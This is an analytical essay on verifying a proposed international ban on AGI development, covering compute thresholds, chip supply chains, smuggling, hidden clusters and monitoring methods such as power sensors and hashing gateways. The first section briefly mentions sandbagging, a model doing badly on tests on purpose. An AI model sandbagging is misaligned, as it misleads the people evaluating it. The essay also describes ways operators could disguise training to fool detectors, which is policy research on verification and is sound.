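Negotiators in other fields have separated permitted from forbidden activities by physical property, by purpose and by scale.

Uranium has the clearest physical line between weapons and other uses. Power stations mostly use uranium in which about 3 to 5% of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, while bombs typically need around 90%. An inspector can take a sample and measure the percentage, and two laboratories will agree on the result. Some research reactors and submarines also use highly enriched uranium, so the line isn't perfect.

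*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that past verification relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out how a model functions from its weights, but their methods do not yet give conclusive answers. The nearest substitute would be a test score. A ban on every system that passed a long series of professional examinations would wrongly forbid one that was good at examinations but could not manage a project for a month. It would miss a system that became much more capable once connected to other software, and it might miss one that did badly on purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, warns that armed forces testing advanced models will have to allow for sandbagging.

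The Chemical Weapons Convention separates banned from permitted chemicals by purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Convention therefore allows chlorine for treating water but bans its use in bombs. This rule is valuable because it also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

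An equivalent rule would forbid any work intended to produce AGI. Intent would be unusually easy to prove now, because several companies announce that AGI is their goal. The rule would therefore forbid much of their work on products that fall well short of AGI. Once the ban took effect, they would presumably stop announcing the goal, and inspectors would have to guess their intent. The rule would also miss a company that wanted only a better assistant and built AGI by accident. Scher and colleagues, who want their agreement to prevent accidents as well, avoid having to prove intent by presuming it. Under their agreement, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

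Chemical inspectors can also compare how much of an ingredient a factory holds with how much its products require, and ask the operator to explain a large excess. This check would work poorly for AI, because there is no normal amount of compute for a general-purpose model. More compute usually makes a better product, so a company can always give an innocent reason for using more.

The remaining way to draw the line is by scale. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their compute thresholds. A numerical limit avoids many disputes over definitions. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons that states can count and cap. Dumbacher similarly groups AGI with the internet and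 automation, for which states have accepted informal controls at most, and argues that arms control has depended on visible tests, quantities or uses. Both have a point about the finished system, but a compute threshold partly answers them because inspectors can count chips and calculate FLOP.

Such a rule has to cover changes to existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues count later adjustments to a model, including reinforcement learning, as training. They set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main limit of 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Without the lower limit, a developer could take one of these models and continue training it.

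A compute threshold would wrongly forbid a very large model for forecasting the weather or discovering drugs. The draft deals with this by letting its technical body authorise exceptions, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP. But officials then still have to judge what a model is for. A medical model that reads research papers, reasons about patients and talks to doctors would be hard to distinguish from a general assistant.

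The threshold would miss a more efficient system trained below the limit, as well as improvements that involve no training. An engineer can improve an existing model with better instructions or software tools without adding to its training compute. Daley therefore calls compute "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". The compute threshold is still the most practical of the three lines, because inspectors could apply it before the system exists and without having to judge anyone's intentions.

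### Why research is harder to limit than training

Scher and colleagues would restrict research so that better algorithms could not make up for a lack of compute. The restrictions would cover better methods of training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across many sites to escape monitoring, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

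Research ideas can't be measured in FLOP the way training runs can. The draft restricts training improvements that would "significantly" increase a system's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute it needs, but the effect of an idea is often unknown until someone tries it. The exemption for applications has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind most large language models, as an example of how suddenly an innovation can advance the field. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper on machine translation. An official applying the draft's rules at the time could easily have classed that paper as research on an application and allowed it.

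The precedents in the draft restricted work that was easier to define than AGI development. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain experiments and could specify which ones, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever discovered it, though whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. Scher and colleagues also admit that knowledge of AI has already spread through private companies, which makes it harder to control.

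Research is also harder to observe than training. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips, but work on a different approach to machine intelligence "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", according to the draft itself. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might work for the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues describe as critical to frontier development, and perhaps for all 5,000 at the leading companies. It would be harder to monitor the 70,000 or so people who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions with at least basic technical knowledge.

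Another provision of the draft would limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before each run started. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This would make it difficult to use a discovery at scale without revealing it, at least at a monitored site. It would not stop people from making discoveries, because researchers usually try new ideas on small models first, and the draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored.

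### How the answer depends on the ban

| What the agreement bans | How easily inspectors could recognise it | Integration | Closest past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated ASI project | Easily, if the state keeps it separate | Low | Long-range missiles |
| Large training runs | Fairly easily by size, but they must tell training from inference | High | Between warships and biotechnology |
| A level of capability | Poorly, and only after training | Very high | Cyber weapons |

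Katzke and Futerman are largely right about a dedicated ASI project, but a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason not to build one. It could put the work inside a commercial laboratory, with the usual staff and a product to show visitors. If commercial training remained unlimited, companies could also approach AGI without any secret project. Katzke and Futerman later describe the target of an agreement as projects developing frontier general-purpose systems, a much larger category that includes the leading AI companies' work on their main products.

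A ban on AI above a set level of capability would come closest to what its supporters want, but inspectors could not test a system against that limit until it existed, and even then they might disagree about the result.

A ban on large training runs is more practical because inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was going to produce AGI or just a better chatbot, since both would be over the limit. But forbidding commercial models along with dangerous ones would interfere with an important industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty largely avoids this problem by letting its members keep their nuclear power stations. If the ban also needed limits on research to keep working, as Scher and colleagues believe, part of it would be about as hard to check as the Biological Weapons Convention.

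## Does the need for AI chips make a secret project visible?

A limit on training compute works only if inspectors know where the AI chips are. Supporters of a ban think the need for these chips gives it an advantage over earlier treaties, because very few companies can make them and the largest data centres are easy to see from space. This is a good argument for the sites where companies train frontier models today. It is much weaker for a training run just above the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, because fewer than a thousand chips could complete it in a month.

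### Who makes the chips

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Chip factories (fabs) use these machines to produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

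The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies that can send data to the logic die quickly. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC also dominates the next step, packaging, which joins logic and memory in one unit. No other company can yet match its scale or success rate.

Chip design is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined nominal computing power of 23 million H100s. Google has its own chips, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Google's partner Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

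Most finished chips go to a few buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

With so few producers, inspectors could plausibly record every new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If that failed, states could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret fab for frontier chips today, because such fabs are too large and complex. They assess only the technical side, not whether governments and companies would accept the controls.

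### China's own production

China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older ones. Huawei designs the chips, and its best current model has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

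Memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Part of its 2026 production depends on smuggled memory and on Samsung memory that it stockpiled before export controls tightened. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These figures are less reassuring to someone enforcing a ban than to an American official worried about commercial competition, because even 1% of Nvidia's output would be hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year. Controls on ASML and TSMC would not reveal where those chips went. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and would start with poor information. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little is public.

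### Uranium, nerve agents and chips

Past treaties covered supply chains that were much harder to control than the one for AI chips. A state that wants a uranium bomb can mine or buy ore, convert the uranium into a gas and enrich it in centrifuges. A state can also make a plutonium bomb by running a reactor and chemically separating plutonium from the used fuel. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, and no single company controls the supply of centrifuges. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

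Nerve agents take even less to make, since many of their ingredients have industrial uses and ordinary chemical equipment can process them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin at its own compound and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. A cult could not make advanced AI chips, and at present most states couldn't either.

The advantage is smaller once the chips leave the factory. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swipe and identify in a laboratory, sometimes years later. A chip in storage leaves no such trace, and the heat from a chip in use doesn't distinguish it from other machines. Private companies also buy AI chips by the million, while weapons-grade uranium has never had a comparable commercial market.

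### A forbidden run in an ordinary building

The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give two years because their table assumes the chips run at full nominal speed.

A cheat who wanted to finish faster would need more chips, about 965 to perform 10^24 operations in 30 days. Thirty days is about 2.59 million seconds, so one chip could perform about 1.04 × 10^21 operations in that time.

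Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 965 of them would draw about 0.7 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a whole data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume a total of about one kilowatt per chip. By these estimates, the cluster would need about 1 to 1.5 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site that Epoch AI listed in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts, at least 600 times as much.

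The times in this table assume the same 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The descriptions of each site come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
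| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A hidden cluster of 965 chips would not necessarily produce AGI. In a year, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twelve times the limit but only about three times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. The limit is deliberately low to leave this margin, but a violator with 10,000 hidden chips could exceed 10^26 FLOP in a year.

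### What satellites and power meters would show

Satellites can reveal a lot about a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts saw land clearing in October 2023 and judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly from coloured smears that spinning fans left in the images. They later looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. But Huawei was not hiding the site. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the analysts could also use company disclosures and government announcements.

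Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images. It missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a firm size limit for detection, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the result makes physical sense, because small data centres use the same cooling equipment as other commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft would take sharper pictures, but of the same equipment, and the suspected state could close its airspace to them.

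Electricity records have a similar weakness. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from most offices, but not from cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could eventually visit that many, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and this excludes other buildings that could hold a small cluster.

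Scher and colleagues want inspectors to visit any site with unusually high power use, even aluminium smelters, in case someone has converted one into a data centre. Their draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

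### Following the chips and asking the people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because small sites are hard to find and partly because developers may learn to train one model across several sites, none of them very large.

To find chips already in use, investigators would start with sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. They could compare what a company bought with what it declared, then visit to count the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also compensate owners who moved their chips to monitored sites, and domestic police could run sting operations against smugglers.

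Under their timetable, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A cluster of 965 chips falls just below the second cut-off, so it might remain unregistered until day 100. By then it could have completed three forbidden runs. Negotiators could close this gap by lowering the second cut-off to a few hundred chips, but investigators would then have many more clusters to find in the first ten days.

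People who know about a hidden site might also report it. Even a small project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and some of them may fear AGI. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews quickly, because neither needs new technology. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Spies can work without the suspected state's cooperation, but other countries may find it hard to check what the spies report. A project with 965 chips would need fewer people than a giant data centre, so fewer people could expose it.

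### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls provide some evidence of how well governments can track chips today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

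Nearly 300,000 of these chips appear in indictments or press investigations. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In another, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

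Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It assumed that known cases probably make up about a quarter of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The two central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is encouraging because the second doesn't depend on the detection rate, but both rely on uncertain press reports. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling on the likely scale significantly undermines the controls.

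Trade statistics can also reveal large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI, the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But 965 H100s would cost only about $30 million at 2025 prices and would hardly show up in figures of this size.

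An agreement should expose hidden chips better than export controls do. Dealers in China can now sell restricted chips legally, and their customers have good reason to keep quiet. If China joined an agreement, its police would have to look for hidden chips, and owners could declare smuggled ones without losing them. The American authorities may also know more than outside researchers, since they put a hold on shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case long before the charges became public. But the smugglers were mostly commercial brokers. A government that decided to cheat could hide its purchases better than they did, and it would control the police meant to investigate.

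### Chips that nobody can trace

Smuggled chips are only part of the missing stock. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of these chips, partly because it leaves out smaller sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

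A million chips would be enough for about a thousand clusters of 965, though most of the untraced chips probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners never had to report them. Public records are far from the accuracy a low limit would require. To be sure that fewer than 965 chips were missing from a stock of 20.2 million, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.995% of them.

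Public estimates cannot come close to this. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its figures for Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Treaty inspectors with access to sales records and serial numbers would do far better, though they'd still depend on what each government chose to show them.

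The stock of chips is also growing quickly. Nvidia is expected to make more chips in 2026 alone than the 20.2 million in the earlier count. An agreement that tracked every new chip would stop the number of untraced chips from growing, but each year of delay would add to the number investigators had to find.

### Accounting for chips as the IAEA accounts for uranium

Nuclear inspectors already try to detect the loss of small amounts from a very large stock. The IAEA uses a unit called a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. States declare their nuclear facilities and keep accounts of the material in them. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements and aim to notice a missing significant quantity before the state could turn it into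 a weapon. For unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to do this within about a month.

A similar unit for AI could be the number of chips that can complete a forbidden run in a month, which is 965 H100s. The world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would then make up about 21,000 units. The IAEA already accounts for more than 200,000 significant quantities, most of them in used reactor fuel, so there is a precedent for accounting on this scale. Chips are also easier to count than some nuclear material, because inspectors can check serial numbers one by one, whereas they have to accept measurement errors in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder. However, the number of chips needed for a dangerous run may fall every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little.

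Accounting works best at sites that a state has declared. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha and found none missing. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and at sites that inspectors did not visit. The accounts were correct for the declared material, but they gave the world false confidence. After the Gulf War the IAEA drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it.

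Inspectors did catch a false declaration in North Korea. The government said in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Laboratory samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the false declaration more than a decade before the test, but other states failed to stop the programme.

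Outside information exposed Iran's secret enrichment plants. An exiled opposition group revealed the one at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence agencies found another inside a mountain at Fordow, and their governments made it public in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium. An agency that verified chips would probably also have to depend on defectors and foreign intelligence to find hidden sites.

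Intelligence agencies would have much less time to find a secret AI cluster than they had to find Iran's enrichment plants, however. Natanz and Fordow took years to build, and each had to run for a long time before it could produce enough material for a bomb. A cluster of 965 chips would fit in about ten shipping containers or an existing building, and it would finish the banned training run in a month. The agencies would have little chance of finding it in that time unless someone had already noticed that the chips were missing.

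## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

A government could declare every AI chip it had and still train a forbidden model on them, in a data centre that inspectors had already visited. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, or 1% of a month. Inspectors who accounted for 98% of the site's computing over a month could still miss two forbidden runs. They would need to know in detail what the chips were doing, which the operator would have good reasons to keep secret.

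### What an inspector would learn

The usual proposal is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. Inspectors check that the register is accurate, then subtract the chip-hours they can explain from the total available. The site passes if the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

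Daley expects that a monitor checking compliance might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are, and might want to see the network traffic and the training job itself. A rival could also learn from the answers how quickly the monitored state could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a bare series of reports would show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

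Of these secrets, any method of verification has to protect the model weights, the training code and military work above all. A rival that copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it, and one that saw the training code could improve its own. If the armed forces also used the data centre, its records might show what they were planning. The number of chips is much less sensitive. Outside analysts already estimate the size of large data centres from satellite images, so an inspector's count would add little to what a rival knew.

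### What nuclear inspectors are allowed to see

Nuclear inspectors have often needed only a number to check compliance. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors checked how many warheads a missile carried. The host crew opened the missile and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes without seeing the design. The INF Treaty's missile sensor used a similar approach. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that it measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which carried a different arrangement of warheads.

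It is much harder to prove that an object is a genuine warhead without revealing how it works. Researchers have designed devices for this, called information barriers, that take sensitive measurements and display only whether the object passes. The host worries that the device secretly records the design, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a way to reduce both worries. Inspectors compare the warhead with a reference warhead they have already authenticated, and a mask of unknown composition scrambles the measurements so that they cannot work out the design. The latest version uses no digital electronics, so neither side has to prove that a computer works as claimed. After decades of such research, no treaty has yet used an information barrier to authenticate warheads.

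Inspecting AI development would be harder than inspecting warheads. A type of warhead stays much the same for years, so inspectors can use one reference object for many inspections, but a data centre runs different jobs every day. The evidence is also digital, so it would be difficult to check without relying on somebody's computer.

### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

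| Layer | What it would do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips log their own work | Basic versions exist | Chips may come from suppliers the other side distrusts |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs development | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Check that declared work adds up to the site's total, using power draw for example | Needs development | Needs trusted computers to re-run the work |
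| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready | Staff may be loyal to the project |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Ready | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without permission | In use | Others cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expect that a state could evade the first three layers until substantial further research is done. Their scheme covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower, so a system that met their standard could still miss a violation.

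The methods that rely on people protect secrets badly. An engineer who can assure an inspector that a laboratory isn't training a forbidden model also knows how it trains the permitted ones, and could reveal this in an interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to a precedent for such interviews, however, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the plants they visit.

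### Listening to the power supply

An operator cannot use software to change the reading from a sensor on the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart 97% of the time on models that were new to it. It recognized training mainly by the brief drop in the chip's power use when the program updated the weights.

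The two researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even though it had no examples of the disguise it was being tested on. In the fourth, they trained only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts between stretches of inference. The detector caught between 48% and 88% of these recordings, and at least 98% after they added a rule that looked for the dip in power. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, which a patient government might accept.

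Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what permitted work looked like in a chip's supply current and treated anything else as suspicious, so he didn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The method caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the original recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, contaminating about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training.

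Both experiments used a single chip. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. A large training run needs many chips, so inspectors could ignore most of these alarms by looking for many chips that behave suspiciously at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an external power meter can detect synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, when it is hidden among work declared as inference. A cheat would presumably respond by letting the chips drift out of step, which would make the training somewhat less efficient.

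Power readings are much less useful for working out how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the most expensive operations on an Nvidia A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest, depending mainly on the number format. An operator could therefore declare work that seemed to need a lot of energy, run it on data that needed less, and spend the difference on hidden work. They calculated the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in its declared format:

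| What inspectors know | Most hidden work they could miss |
|---|---|
| Power draw and number format | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work resembles the language-model computations tested | 7.1% |
| Also a narrower range for the chip's overhead power | 5.9% |

The first figure is a theoretical worst case, and it can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. In a real test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The second figure assumes that inspectors can observe the chip's clock speed, but no method of doing so is ready to deploy. Without one, the worst case stays near 100% even if inspectors re-run the declared work.

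Even the lowest figure, 5.9%, is too high for a large site. At nominal speed, that share of the capacity of 100,000 H100s would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month. If the A100 result carries over to newer chips, this would be enough for fifteen forbidden runs. Inspectors could use power meters as an alarm but could not rely on them to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

The sensor could also be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and have reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model processed it. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well with only one measurement in 256. Negotiators could therefore agree on a slow sensor, but this would protect secrets only if less frequent measurements also reveal less, which the experiment did not test.

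### Keeping records and checking some of them later

Another approach is to record all the data but show inspectors almost none of it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes such a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Devices on the network cables copy the data that pass through and calculate a hash of each record. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the record, and nobody can reconstruct the contents from it. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the operator keeps the records.

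Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching records in a secure facility with no outside connection. Computers there can rerun the job to confirm that it gives the recorded result. They report only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the job was permitted. The weights and the users' text never leave the facility.

Random checks can find false records even when they are rare. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are.

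Re-running a job proves little if an honest computer may give a slightly different answer the second time, because a cheat could blame the difference on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that current inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the inspector knows the relevant settings. Faulty hardware could still cause mismatches. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate these, because excusing every mismatch would give cheats an excuse too, while treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

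Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a gateway that would hash all data entering or leaving a site. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, because optical splitters would let each observe what the other's equipment sends. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. Nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware. In a working draft, Cankaya aims for the full system to be installed within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, but a real system might well miss these targets.

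The gateway would also leak, because an operator could hide data in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that at a site with 200,000 chips, this might carry 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running should prevent most of this leakage. More seriously, the gateway would keep the results of forbidden training from leaving the site but would not stop the training itself. A government could finish a model inside the site, expel the inspectors and take the model out. To detect the training, inspectors would also need taps on the cables between the chips, or some other check on what happens inside.

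### Trusting a chip or a proof

Many recent AI chips support confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that its operator cannot read and certify which program it ran. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected a program and ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. He thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it for state secrets because its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China. He expects a fuller system to take a few years.

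A rival government would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check this, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Engineers could instead attach a secure processor to existing chips, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone interferes with it. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Both governments would still have to trust the added processor, but it could be much simpler than an AI chip and so easier to examine.

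The neatest solution would be a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure that would let an operator prove, for example, that a model had produced a given answer while revealing nothing else about the model. But according to Kimpson and colleagues, a "hollow" model that takes little compute can pass existing proofs of inference. Better mathematics may fix that fault, but not the more basic problem that a proof covers only declared work. An operator could prove every job it declared and leave others undeclared, so inspectors would still need a physical measure of the site's total computing.

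### Slow cables

Using slow cables to restrict a data centre to inference is a cruder method, but it would reveal much less. Inspectors could divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups. They would then check the cables without seeing any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this approach especially promising and suggests it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

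A group of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself. Inspectors would have to make the groups smaller for faster chips, which could interfere with serving the largest models. Checking for slow cables is the proposal most like counting covered warheads, because inspectors check a simple physical fact and learn little else.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

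Daley argues that progress in monitoring could make a deal less likely. Software that can find a forbidden training run in a site's data can find other things there too. A government has to consider what a rival could infer from the data today, and from stored copies with better AI in ten years, so it will want to share less. The other side is then less sure of compliance, and opponents of the agreement in that country can use the doubt to demand more proof. Providing it requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying.

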